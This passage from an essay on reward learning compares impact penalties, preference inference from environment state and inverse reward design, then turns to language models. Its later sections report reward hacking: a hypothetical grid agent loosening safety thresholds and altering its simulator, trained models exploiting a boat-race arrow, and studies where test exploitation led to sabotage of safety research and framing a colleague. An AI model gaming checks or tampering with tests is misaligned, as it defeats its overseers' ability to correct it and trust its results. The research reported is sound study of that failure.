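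The exchange removes part of the disagreement, because RLSP was never meant to replace a penalty. But it doesn't show that penalties prevent catastrophe. The evidence for them comes mostly from small grids, and Overman and Bayati say their method, which controls a long-run average, is less suited to extremely rare disasters.

An agent could also combine the approaches. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 that it could use a penalty as its starting belief about the reward and then learn the reward from people, or that it could learn from people which future tasks to protect. The first kind of agent would be careful with the far-away vase until it had evidence that Alice didn't mind.

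### A comparison that could decide between them

Existing tests can't settle the dispute. In the grid worlds designed to test penalties, nobody in the environment has been arranging things before the robot arrives. If RLSP assumed that someone had, it would wrongly infer preferences from the position of a box that a researcher put there to block the way. Shah left RLSP out of those tests for this reason. He expects that a much more capable version could pass most of them in a realistic setting, but nobody has shown this.

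The tests by Shah and colleagues are no fairer to penalties. The researchers gave Alice a past that suited RLSP, and their apple test required the robot to infer its task, which penalties are not meant to do.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer to a fair test. It has 201 office-style tasks in which an agent can do what the user asked but also make changes the user didn't authorise. It varies the state of the files and records as well as the instruction. But the tasks come from 47 templates, so how the files are arranged is not evidence of what a real person cares about.

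A comparison that could decide between these methods would use a place that people had arranged for their own use, such as a shared drive that an office had kept for years. One agent would have only the written task, a second would also have a penalty for making changes, a third would instead infer preferences from the drive, and a fourth would do both. Some tasks should require irreversible changes, such as deleting old drafts. Others should put at risk things that people have visibly looked after, or things that matter but have never needed any care, like the far-away vase. The designers should set the strength of each method without seeing the scores, and the owners of the files should judge both the work and the damage afterwards.

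The comparison should measure how much useful work each agent does for a given amount of damage. If the penalty agent can avoid serious damage only by refusing to delete the drafts, while the inferring agent deletes them and spares the rest, Shah is right that neutrality about values makes an agent less useful. The case for limiting change is stronger if the inferring agent confidently destroys important files because nothing in the environment showed that they mattered, and the penalty agent spares them and still does most of the work.

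## How much the evidence can settle, and what happens when the model of people is wrong

An agent that infers preferences from an office's shared drive could delete an important file for two reasons. There may have been nothing on the drive that could show the file mattered, or the agent may have misread the evidence because it had the wrong idea of how the staff behave. More evidence of the same kind doesn't help in the first case, and in the second it can do harm by making the agent surer of a wrong answer.

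### Separating preferences from mistakes

RLSP and inverse reward design both rely on the noisily rational formula to connect what people want with what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an agent could learn without knowing that connection. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, meaning whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including skill, bias and forgetfulness. The agent sees only the behaviour. They consider the best case, in which the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation and has nothing more to learn from observation.

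Even then, the agent could attribute any reward to the person, because every reward function is compatible with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. This ambiguity is more serious than the familiar ones in inverse reinforcement learning. It changes which outcomes the person is taken to prefer, which doubling a reward doesn't do, and it remains even if the agent watches her in more environments, which can settle some other ambiguities. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, that whatever the agent does, its regret would be at least half the largest possible under some reward it can't rule out.

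Scientists often deal with a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest. The main result of the paper is that this doesn't work either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they construct three useless explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
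- At every moment, the person wants to do exactly what she does.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always picks the worst option.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and each of these explanations adds only a few lines to a description of that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation has to add much more. For example, it must specify how far irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

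Reversing the signs of the rewards and beta in the correct explanation gives another rival, which is about as complex as the original. Suppose again that Alice's reward is −4 for breaking the vase and −1 for going round it. With beta at 1, she goes round it with probability 0.95. The probability is the same if the rewards are 4 and 1 and beta is −1, which means that she tends to choose the worse option. A robot that accepted this second explanation would break the vase to benefit her.

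To rule it out, the robot needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, such as the assumption that beta is positive. The robot can't get this from observation alone. But people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal ones would let an agent learn the rest from data.

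The usual assumption, that people are noisily rational, is fairly modest. Jeon and colleagues show that if a robot knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, the noisily rational formula adds the least further information. Beta falls as the shortfall grows and becomes negative if the shortfall is large enough, so the robot still has to assume that people do better than chance.

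The formula also treats mistakes as random, but many are not. If Alice forgets every week to water her plants, a robot using the formula will count each lapse as new evidence that she wants them dry.

### A reward for the room exactly as it is

In RLSP, too many explanations also fit the evidence, and there is less evidence because the robot sees only one state instead of everything Alice would do. One such explanation is a reward of 1 for the observed state and 0 for every other state, which corresponds to the explanation that Alice wants to do exactly what she does.

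Suppose her room contains ten objects, each of which could be in one of two places, and she has had time to move them all. If she cares only about the vase, she puts it where she wants it and leaves the other nine anywhere, so the probability of this exact arrangement is about 1/512. If she strongly wanted this arrangement, the probability would be close to 1. The evidence therefore favours the reward for this exact arrangement by a factor of about 512, and each further object she doesn't care about would double that factor. The robot would conclude that she wanted everything where it was.

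Shah and colleagues' short list of features rules out such rewards, so it matters where the list comes from. Shah thinks the dynamics are facts that a powerful AI system should learn anyway, but he is unsure whether features are also facts or more like values. Natural ways of describing the world may imply a good list, or the list may only seem natural because people already use it. If it only seems natural, whoever chooses the features has supplied some of the values the robot was meant to infer.

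A robot that doesn't know the environment's dynamics could still look for patterns and preserve them, for example by protecting vases because most are intact. But Shah points out that most cliffs have no warning signs, so the same robot might stop people from putting one up. A robot that knows the dynamics can tell the two cases apart, because people have to take care to keep a vase intact, while a cliff has no sign unless someone puts one up.

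### Preferences that leave no trace

Some preferences would stay hidden even from a robot with the right features, dynamics and model of people. Shah's example is quasars, the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies, which nobody can affect. The number of quasars is the same in every history the robot considers, so the weight on quasars adds the same amount to each history's reward and cancels out, as the lava weight did when Alice wrote her proxy for a garden without lava. The robot therefore learns nothing about how much people value quasars, however long it observes them.

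People have strong preferences about the air, even if they don't have strong ones about quasars. But they evolved to suit the atmosphere rather than changing it to suit themselves, so the robot finds no sign of the effort that RLSP relies on. It might infer that people don't care what the air contains.

The robot might also infer that people want more carbon dioxide, since they have been adding it. This resembles RLSP's mistake about Alice's batteries. Unlike the quasars, which give the robot no evidence, the carbon dioxide gives it misleading evidence, because people emit it as a side effect of other activities, such as heating their homes.

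### Combining several kinds of evidence

A preference that leaves no trace in a room may still show in some other choice. A clean living room is little evidence of whether Alice minds a robot reaching past her face, but if she switches the robot off when it does, that is fairly clear evidence that she minds.

Jeon and colleagues' reward-rational choice framework lets a robot use both kinds of evidence. The table shows the options for each kind and the "grounding" of each option, which is the behaviour the robot scores in its place.

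| Evidence | Options | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy reward | The proxies she could have written | The paths an agent would take in training under each proxy |
| A demonstration | The paths she could have shown | The path itself |
| The state of a room | The states people could have left it in | The histories that end in each state, all equally likely |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The path so far followed by standing still, or the robot's whole path |
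| A comparison | The two paths on offer | The path itself |

What a choice reveals depends on how the options differ. If Alice compares two paths that both end at the goal, the robot learns nothing about how much she values reaching it. A demonstration that ends at the goal gives evidence about this, because she could have ended it elsewhere.

The robot combines its evidence by multiplying the probabilities of the choices, as it did for separate proxies, but it gives each kind of choice its own beta.

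Jeon and colleagues illustrated this in 2020 with a robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distances from a person and a table. They considered 1,371 sets of weights for these three features. A proxy reward gave the right motion in two training scenes, but many of the weights consistent with it gave bad motions in two new scenes. The robot then showed the designer an inefficient path that stayed too close to the table, and the designer improved it. After one more comparison between two paths, all the remaining weights gave the right path in all four scenes. The example shows that different kinds of evidence can complement each other, but the designer never made a mistake and the robot knew in advance which three features mattered.

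Jeon and colleagues tested which kind of evidence a robot should ask for, using simulated people in grid worlds. Demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. They also point out that a person's choice of feedback is itself evidence. If Alice switches the robot off when she could have nudged it, she probably thought a nudge would not be enough.

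Combining sources helps the robot infer any preference that would have changed at least one of the choices. It doesn't help with preferences about quasars, because none of the options affects them. It also doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, because reversing the sign of the reward and of every beta leaves each probability in the product the same. The sources can confirm one another only if the robot first assumes that people are trying to do well.

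The robot would also become overconfident if the same mistake affected the choices, as it would with copied proxies. For example, Alice might forget the vase both when she writes the reward and when she compares two paths.

### Using inverse reward design as a starting point for RLSP

A reader asked Shah whether there was a principled way to combine RLSP with inverse reward design. He thought the two fitted together well, except that inverse reward design needs a training environment separate from the real world, whereas RLSP assumes a single complex environment in which people have been acting. He proposed that the robot apply inverse reward design during training, then use the resulting posterior as its prior for RLSP in the real world.

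Suppose the robot finishes training with the two lava weights, −10 and +10, still equally likely. In its new surroundings it finds signs that a resident took a 6-step route round a lava pit when she could have crossed it in 3 steps. With beta at 1, she would do this with probability 0.999 if lava is bad and about 0.000002 if it is good. The robot is now almost certain that lava is bad, and its average lava weight is close to −10, so it would avoid the pit even without planning for the worst case. Shah thought it plausible that combining evidence from the designers' reward choices and the state of the environment would make cautious planning unnecessary in this way.

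He also said the idea was hard to test, because nobody had arranged the test maps for inverse reward design to suit themselves. He and his colleagues had objected to using the proxy as a prior, and the same objection applies here, because the posterior from inverse reward design still describes what Alice asked for rather than what explains the state of her room.

The same reader asked how RLSP would compare with recording many people for months and applying inverse reinforcement learning to the recordings. Shah guessed that using the recordings would work much better, partly because they contain far more data. He also thought RLSP was more fragile, because slight errors in the dynamics, features or actions could cause large errors in the inferred reward.

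### Dust, moving boxes and flatmates

Shah's example of an error in the dynamics is a robot that can tell dusty vases from clean ones but doesn't know that dust settles by itself. Suppose Alice has been away for a month, and the robot thinks it equally likely that a dusty vase is worth 4 or 0 to her. If it knew that dust settles by itself, it would leave those odds unchanged.

Without that knowledge, the robot has to assume that she put the dust there. If doing so takes her one step, the calculation is the same as for one trip round the intact vase, and the robot mistakenly raises the probability that she likes dusty vases to 0.78. That probability reaches 0.93 after two dusty vases and 0.998 after five.

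RLSP can also mistake a means for an end. It assumes that Alice's plans end when the robot arrives, so it explains her actions only by the rewards she has received by then. Shah imagines that the robot arrives the day before she moves house and finds her living room full of boxes. Suppose the effort of packing has a reward of −5, and having her belongings in the new home tomorrow has a reward of 20. RLSP leaves out the 20. If Alice doesn't value boxes for their own sake, packing has a total reward of −5 in this model, and the probability that she packs is 0.007. If having boxes in the living room has a reward of 10, the total is 5 and the probability is 0.993. Starting from even odds, the robot becomes more than 99% sure that she likes living with boxes, and it may try to keep them there on moving day.

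A model that included the next day would make packing almost certain whether or not she likes the boxes, so the boxes would be no evidence that she does. According to Shah, he and his colleagues had copied the assumption from a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, where it makes more sense. They noticed the mistake when the work was nearly finished and kept the original version because it had worked well enough.

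RLSP also assumes that only one person has been acting, so when people's wishes conflict, the robot can end up ignoring one person's preference because of what another did. Suppose Alice cares about the vase, her flatmate doesn't, and each has crossed the room once. The robot finds the vase broken. If it assumes that one person made both crossings, the probability that this person cares about the vase falls from 0.50 to 0.09. If it knows that an indifferent flatmate made one of them, the probability that Alice cares falls only to 0.45, because the flatmate could easily have broken the vase.

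### Assuming the wrong options

A robot can know what someone did and still be wrong about what else she could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapper is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes bright wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

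They tested such errors in four 20-by-20 grid worlds containing lava and a goal. A simulated person picked the best path from her real options, and the robot interpreted her choice as if she had chosen from a different set. The researchers measured regret against a robot that knew her real options, so negative regret means the error helped. Each row below averages 24 trials.

| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best path? | Average regret |
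|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some wrongly included | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some wrongly included | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. In the last row, one trial, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for about half the total. The person had only bad paths to choose from. The worst cases arise when her choice is the worst path the robot thinks she could have taken, because the robot then infers the opposite of what she wants.

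The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's options with the robot's turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues proved that such errors cancel on average if both arrangements are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set. There is no reason to expect a real robot's errors to balance this way. In a fifth grid, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed she could have stopped elsewhere. This small, natural difference led to a regret of 0.67.

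Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards overestimating a person's options. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, a person uses a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee. She wants the cup upright, but the arm is so hard to control that she always spills at least 75% of the coffee. If the robot assumes she could have shown it any movement, it concludes she wants the coffee spilled.

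A small calculation shows how both recommendations can be right. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that she wants to keep the coffee or to spill it, and that each 25% spilled is worth −1 or +1 to her accordingly. Her real options are to spill 75% or 100%, and she spills 75%. With beta at 1, the robot's conclusion depends on the options it assumes:

| Amounts the robot thinks she could have spilled | Probability that she wants to keep the coffee |
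|---|---|
| 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% | 0.05 |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 0.12 |
| 75% or 100% | 0.73 |
| 75% only | 0.50 |

Adding the 100% spill to the first row improves the inference a little, because the robot then knows she avoided something worse. This is a reason to assume more options. Removing the better options she never had helps much more, which is a reason to assume fewer. But if the robot removes everything except what she did, it learns nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that, when the person never makes mistakes, a robot that assumes too few options will at worst learn nothing, while one that assumes too many can become certain of the wrong reward.

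The two papers also disagree about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey found, in a proof and four simulated tasks, that assuming too many options makes a robot overconfident. In the grid worlds of Freedman and colleagues, assuming too many tended to make the robot underconfident. Freedman and colleagues selected their option sets at random from paths that would each be best under some reward, so the effect may depend on which options the robot adds or omits as well as how many.

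A robot can't learn what a person is capable of just by watching her, because she will usually show it her better attempts. If she has two options and a beta of 5, there is at most a 29% chance that she shows the worse one even once in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore generate alternatives by altering her demonstrations, either by adding noise, using fewer joystick commands or holding the commands steadier. The altered versions tend to spill more coffee, so the robot can infer that she was trying not to spill it.

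The researchers tested this with 10 students, who gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. The inferred rewards were more accurate than those from a robot that assumed every path was possible, and the participants preferred the results. But they had deliberately made the tasks too hard to demonstrate properly, so the study doesn't show how the method treats someone who could have done better and chose not to.

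Both papers studied demonstrations, but the same problem arises when a robot infers preferences from how a room is arranged. If Alice keeps her heavy pans on a low shelf because she can't reach the high one, a robot that assumes she can reach both will infer that she prefers the low one.

### People who are still learning

Another common error is to assume that a person has finished learning. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, tested this in a 5-by-5 grid with 25 possible rewards, so the robot initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. The simulated person was learning by trial and error which moves were rewarded, but the robot modelled her as a noisily rational person who already knew. After 181 demonstrations, the probability of the true reward, averaged over 150 runs, was barely above 4%. The opposite error, assuming that a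 person is still learning when she has finished, was about as bad.

The robot did not need an exact model of how the person learned. In one comparison, its model correctly treated her as learning but had the wrong value for how much she relied on the rewards she actually received later in each attempt. Over a wide range of such errors, the robot still assigned the true reward a probability of at least 20%.

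A learner can even reveal more than an expert. Giles and Chan describe someone who presses one of two buttons and receives an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows that the buttons make no difference, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she likes. A learner who gets an apple and presses the same button again has shown that she likes apples. The robot has to see both presses to infer this. If it sees only a room, it can't tell whether Alice has settled on the room's arrangement or is still trying it out.

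### What a fixed objective would need

Even a robot with a perfect model of its designer can use only the information she provides. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund and colleagues ask how much information would be enough. They imagine a coding agent that manages a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so its code keeps passing. The designer could correct either fault once she knew about it, but she could not list every possible fault in advance.

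Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the information that a safe objective must contain about the true reward:

bits needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × D

Attainability is the average probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, taking whichever outcome has the highest. It matters because naming one safe outcome isn't enough if the agent turns out to be unable to reach it, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives. D measures the gap between the lowest acceptable performance, t, and a value u just above what the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary objective:

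D = t × log₂(t/u) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − u))

If t is 0.5 and u is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With an attainability of one in a million, the designer would need at least 2.3 million bits, which is under 300 kilobytes and smaller than many photo files. The formula alone therefore doesn't make a safe objective impractical. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure because they treat an outcome as a complete record of everything the agent will observe. They suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. For the formula to give a figure that large, u must be extraordinarily close to zero, since halving u adds only about half a bit to D when t is 0.5.

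Marklund and colleagues' theorem also covers inverse reward design, even though their agent takes the proxy literally and inverse reward design treats it as evidence. Inference can't add information about Alice's wishes that was missing from what she provided. If the robot infers a posterior from her proxy and then maximises the average reward under it, it is still pursuing a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues begin their proof with objectives of this kind, which equal the average true reward given what the designer conveyed. A cautious robot also pursues a fixed objective if it gives each state a fixed worst-case score before it learns about its new environment.

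The more important difference is in how preferences generalise. Inverse reward design assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of a few features, so what the robot learns about grass on one map holds on every other. Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. A second theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value, but the groups' values are still independent of each other. They argue that grouping would not help much, because if one outcome is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. But if three weights determined the value of everything, the designer would need to convey only three numbers. Real preferences must lie somewhere between these extremes, and neither side has measured where.

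The theorem doesn't cover RLSP, which infers the reward from the environment where the agent will act. The theorem requires the proxy to be independent of that environment, given the true reward. Alice's garden proxy can meet this requirement, since she can write it without knowing anything about the lava field. Marklund and colleagues also assume that what people want is independent of which outcomes the agent can reach, whereas RLSP relies on people having already shaped their surroundings to suit themselves. RLSP could still be unsafe, but proving that would require different assumptions.

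One of the two ways Marklund and colleagues propose to reduce the risk is to limit the agent's capability. They proved that, under a mild condition, even a little information about the true reward is enough for an agent optimising some proxy to do better than an agent that knows nothing, provided it doesn't optimise the proxy too hard. They limit the agent by penalising departures from uninformed behaviour, much as an impact penalty discourages departures from inaction.

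The other approach is to keep updating the objective while the agent acts, using feedback, questions to the designer and what the environment reveals about her wishes. They leave the question of when this would prevent a catastrophe to later research. A robot that inferred Alice's preferences on its first day and never revised its estimate would still have a fixed objective, however carefully it had studied her room.

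## Whether language models' general knowledge fills the gap

The robots in the earlier experiments started with almost no information about what people care about. They treated lava as equally likely to be good or bad, and one broke the far-away vase because Alice had left no sign that she cared about it. A large language model, by contrast, learns to predict text from huge amounts of human writing, which describes lava as deadly and a broken vase as a loss.

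Some argue that language models provide the sensible prior and ready-made features that older methods lacked. Others reply that a model may have this knowledge without acting on it, and that knowledge of people in general can't show what a particular designer or household wants.

### What a better starting belief would do

In the lava example, a robot that averaged over its candidate rewards went around the lava only if it assigned a probability above 0.65 to lava being bad. A language model would presumably assign a far higher probability. At 0.99, the route across the lava is worth −12.8 on average and the dirt route −6, so the robot goes around without planning for the worst case or asking Alice anything. It could still collect a pot of gold, which a worst-case planner would avoid.

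The same applies to the far-away vase. If general knowledge gives a 0.9 probability that a resident cares about a vase, the robot has good reason to protect it even if she has never walked past it. Evidence that she once walked around the vase would raise the probability to 0.97. Text also describes preferences that leave no trace in the environment, such as the need for breathable air.

Features are a similar case. Lindner and Shah's network couldn't learn from its data that the purple door mattered, but a language model already has words for doors, vases, cracks and keepsakes. Shah's worry that whoever chooses the features supplies some of the values still applies, but the people who wrote the training text and the developers who later shaped the model now make that choice.

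Language models' general knowledge is closest to an average over many people, which is useful only where people agree. In Kapelyukh and Johns's dining-table test, other people's tables predicted the position of a person's plate well but the position of her fork poorly. A language model might have learned that left-handed people lay a table differently, but it would still need evidence that a particular person is left-handed.

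### Reading a grid without instructions

The other objection, that a model may not act on what it knows, can be tested. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the nine environments of *AI Safety Gridworlds* into text and gave them to four language models. In five of the environments, an observed reward serves as the proxy and a hidden reward as the true reward. In the other four, the two rewards are the same and the difficulty comes from something else, such as a changing layout.

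The researchers gave each model only the grid, the symbol that represented it, the moves it could make, and its last few moves. They withheld the goal and the safety rules so that the models could not just recall how to behave in a well-known test. The prompts in this part of the study also left out the observed reward, which the researchers recorded themselves, so a high reward is not evidence that a model was trying to earn it. The experiment measures what a model infers about an environment's purpose when the prompt doesn't state it.

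The table gives average scores over 100 episodes for two of the environments. In Sokoban, the agent must push a box out of the way to reach a goal, and some pushes can't be undone. In the boat race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it can also collect reward by stepping on and off a single arrow.

| Model | Sokoban, observed | Sokoban, hidden | Boat race, observed | Boat race, hidden |
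|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Approximate maximum | 45 | 45 | 50 | 45 |

The boat race provides the best evidence that general knowledge can fill the gap. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before it acts, inferred from the arrows that it should go round the track, and it scored close to the maximum. GPT-5-mini got stuck moving between two cells. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of what the reasoning model achieved without being told the goal.

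Sokoban is the test most like Alice's vase, and every model's hidden reward there was 6.4 to 9.5 points lower than its observed reward. In one of Qwen3-235B-Instruct's five sets of episodes, the two scores differed by exactly 10 points and had the same spread, so the agent probably received the same penalty in every episode. Çağatan and Zhao give this gap little weight because two of the models came fairly close to the maximum on both scores. But the gap suggests that the models did not, by default, treat irreversible changes as something to avoid.

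A third environment has a shortcut through a penalised region and a supervisor who is sometimes absent. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. They seem to have missed the constraint altogether, rather than taken advantage of the supervisor's absence.

The lava results separate knowledge from performance more clearly. The models' written reasoning shows that they recognised the letter L as lava without being told. But in the environment where the lava moves, GPT-5-mini averaged −34.1, against a maximum of about 40. In one failed episode, it planned to get past the lava before turning upward, but it miscounted the columns, turned too early and drove into the lava.

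A good score can be equally misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 41.3 points of hidden reward in a test of whether an agent will let people switch it off, but its reasoning shows that it mistook the switch-off tile for an item to collect and walked straight into it.

All four models date from 2025, and stronger models may read the grids better. Grids are also an awkward way to test general knowledge, because performance depends heavily on counting characters. Every model scored near the maximum when avoiding a hazard needed less precision, as with the water in the island test.

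### When the reward is there to optimise

Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four did badly on both the observed and hidden rewards. After training on the boat race, the two largest scored about 22 on the observed reward and near 0 on the hidden reward. They had learned to keep stepping on and off one arrow, and never tried a full lap.

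The researchers tried giving finer credit for individual steps, lengthening the model's record of its own moves, and prompting it to check whether the obvious move was the best one. In the supervisor test, the prompt delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it. Larger models also had the problem, although the gap between observed and hidden reward in the supervisor test was smaller for the 14-billion-parameter model, which scored about 40 and 25 respectively before the researchers ran out of computing budget.

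These results show that a language model can learn to exploit a proxy as readily as any other agent. They don't show that optimising a proxy overrides knowledge the model would otherwise have used, because the small models had never completed laps even before training. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had completed laps, so training it on the same observed reward would test this directly.

### Telling general knowledge from evidence in the room

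The gridworld study also leaves RLSP's central claim untested, because nobody had lived in the grids. A model that spares a vase in a real room might be responding to signs that Alice takes care of it, or it might spare every vase. Its behaviour would be the same in both cases unless the room contains something that Alice treats differently from most people. The template-based office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* don't distinguish between these explanations either.

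To isolate the inference, researchers could give a model the same instruction in two environments that differ only in their traces of use. For example, they could ask it to free up space on a shared drive that contains a folder of old, badly named files. In one copy of the drive, the records show that somebody has restored the folder twice after it disappeared. In the other, nobody has opened the folder since it arrived. General knowledge about old files applies equally to both copies, so a model that deletes the folder only from the second has used the evidence that people left. If it deletes or keeps the folder in both, it has relied on what it already believed.

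### The same reward under different prompts

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that a reward has to be interpreted in context. Inoculation prompting provides striking evidence that context matters to language models. This technique changes the instructions that accompany flawed training, which changes what a model learns from it.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on models that learn from example answers. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict restaurant review scores, using only reviews in which any mention of ambiance came with a high score. As with the boat's points and its racing, the data could not show which feature mattered. A model trained without an added instruction learned to rely on ambiance and did badly on reviews where the link was reversed. They trained other models on the same reviews with an instruction to give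 higher scores when a review mentioned ambiance. After they removed the instruction, the best of these models recovered most of the lost accuracy.

They did the same with coding answers that pass the one visible test by hard-coding its result. A model whose training prompts asked for code that works only on that test later wrote correct solutions more often, and cheated less, than a model trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

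Reinforcement learning gives a closer parallel to a designer's reward. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks and then misbehaved much more widely, such as by sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. When a prompt during training presented the exploits as acceptable, the models still learned them but did not go on to misbehave more widely.

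Jose and Stastny reproduced this with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect test cases, which the model could pass by ending the program early or hard-coding the expected outputs. One of their prompts included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." They measured misbehaviour in ten ways, including whether the model would frame a colleague for a violation to expand its role. Models that had exploited the tests with such a prompt misbehaved about as much as models that had never learned to exploit them, while models that had exploited the tests without one misbehaved clearly more.

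Both conditions used the same reward and gave it for the same kind of behaviour, but what the model carried over to other situations depended on what the prompt had said about that behaviour. The reward alone therefore doesn't determine what a language model learns from it.

### How this differs from inferring intent

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) hypothesise in *Inoculation Prompting* that a model trained on bad examples perceives malign intent in them and shifts towards a malign character, and that the prompt prevents the shift by "explaining away" the intent. This is a little like working out from the prompt what the designers meant by the reward and behaving accordingly, but it would be hasty to conclude that the model does that.

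Suppose, for example, that there is a 0.1 probability that an assistant disregards what people want, and that such an assistant exploits a flawed test 90% of the time, with or without permission. A well-meaning assistant does so 5% of the time without permission and 90% of the time with it. An exploit without permission then raises to 0.67 the probability that the assistant disregards what people want, while an exploit with permission leaves it at 0.10.

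The inference here is about what sort of assistant exploits tests, whereas inverse reward design infers what the designer wants. Neither of these probabilities shows whether Alice would prefer working code, and nothing in the training procedure compares the reward she wrote with others she could have written. In Tan and colleagues' account of the mechanism, the model's weights change less in one direction when the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising.

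Some evidence supports an effect of meaning. Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. A prompt that described subtle errors in the code prevented wider misbehaviour, while a nearly identical placebo prompt that didn't mention errors did not. But the prompt doesn't have to describe anyone's intentions accurately. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also worked for a model trained to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, which involve no malice.

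Other findings are hard to square with a model that reasons from what its designers consider acceptable:

- Jose and Stastny put the same message into about 56,000 documents and trained a model on them before reinforcement learning. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under challenge, but after learning to exploit the tests it misbehaved more than models without the documents. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.
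- Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could bring the misbehaviour back, even when they meant the opposite.
- In Wichers and colleagues' test of flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective.

A model that had inferred the designers' intent should reach the same conclusion from documents as from a prompt, and should respond differently to a sentence and its opposite. In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of Wichers and colleagues' project abandoned the original theory that the method works by making the instructions agree with the rewarded behaviour. The member thought instead that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training does not strengthen a character that cheats.

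The size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, studied seven set-ups and found that such research is easy to misread, because removing a prompt after training can itself weaken what the model learned. The failure of unrelated and placebo prompts suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. In 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found that misbehaviour was highest on average with a prompt asking the model to hack, but they agreed with a commenter that the rates were too low, and the error bars too wide, to conclude much. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, their models had learned to exploit the tests consistently but became misaligned only occasionally, so there was less for a prompt to prevent.

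Inverse reward design was meant to handle what the designer had not noticed, but in Alice's case somebody has to know about the flaw before writing the prompt. Wichers and colleagues had to name ambiance, and instructions that named another concept did much worse. A broad prompt about malice needs less detail, but it targets bad character, and a robot would not learn from it that lava is missing from the reward.

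### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also apply general knowledge earlier, when it writes the reward. Alice describes the task in a sentence, and the model turns her description into a program that scores the robot's behaviour. If she doesn't mention lava, the model could still add a penalty for it.

The language model can also miss what the designer meant. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot asked to trot. Under a generated reward, it may pull itself along with its front legs and drag the hind ones, which earns plenty of reward for moving forward even though the robot isn't trotting. The paper's system trains a robot on each candidate reward, has a second model describe what is wrong in a video of the result, and revises the reward. The paper defines the gap between the behaviour and the user's intention by an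 implicit human standard, which the system never measures directly during the search, using the second model's assessment of the video instead.

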